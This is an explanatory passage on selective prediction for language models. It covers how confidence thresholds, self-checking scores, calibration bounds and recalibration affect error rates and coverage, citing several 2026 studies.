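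A threshold therefore helps only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested whether checking their own answers gives language models a better confidence score. The baseline score was the average probability of the words in the answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen-7B had an error rate of 37% when it answered the 80% of questions with the highest baseline scores. Using self-checking scores instead lowered the error rate to 27%. If users accept an error rate of 10%, self-checking lets the model answer 46% of the questions instead of 1%. It takes extra computation for each answer.

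On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, self-checking lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44% to 40%. Another score based on word probabilities lowered it to 37.5%. A smaller model, Qwen-1.5B, gave unstable results on TruthfulQA when the wording of the prompt changed. A model that has learned a misconception may judge the same mistake correct when it checks its answer.

Systems should be compared at equal coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues. A model that answers only the easiest half of the questions with 5% errors isn't necessarily better than one that answers 90% of them with 8% errors. Fast and slow settings also need to be compared at equal coverage, since a setting can lower its selective risk just by answering fewer questions.

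Choosing the threshold takes labelled data not used in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes calculating an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold, allowing for chance, and picking the most permissive threshold whose limit meets the target. Suppose the target is at most 5% errors and 300 test answers pass a given threshold. To be 95% confident that the true error rate meets the target, the user can accept at most eight wrong answers, an observed rate of 2.7%. With a small calibration set, the user must therefore accept lower coverage to get the guarantee. A user who tries many thresholds and keeps the best-looking one also needs a method that accounts for that search, because the best result may be due to luck.

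Selective prediction doesn't slow training, but it delays answers to the cases it refers to a person. Those cases can help the model learn if the person's answers become new training examples. If the system drops those cases instead, the model gets no new information about the ones that are hardest for it.

A threshold can stop working when the model or the cases change, so users should recalibrate it after every update. Recalibration takes up more of the work when updates are frequent. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a method for handling changing conditions, which accepts an update only if it improves accuracy on the new cases without reducing it on earlier ones. That check requires labelled examples of the new conditions, so the model may still give confident wrong answers after a change until the labels arrive.
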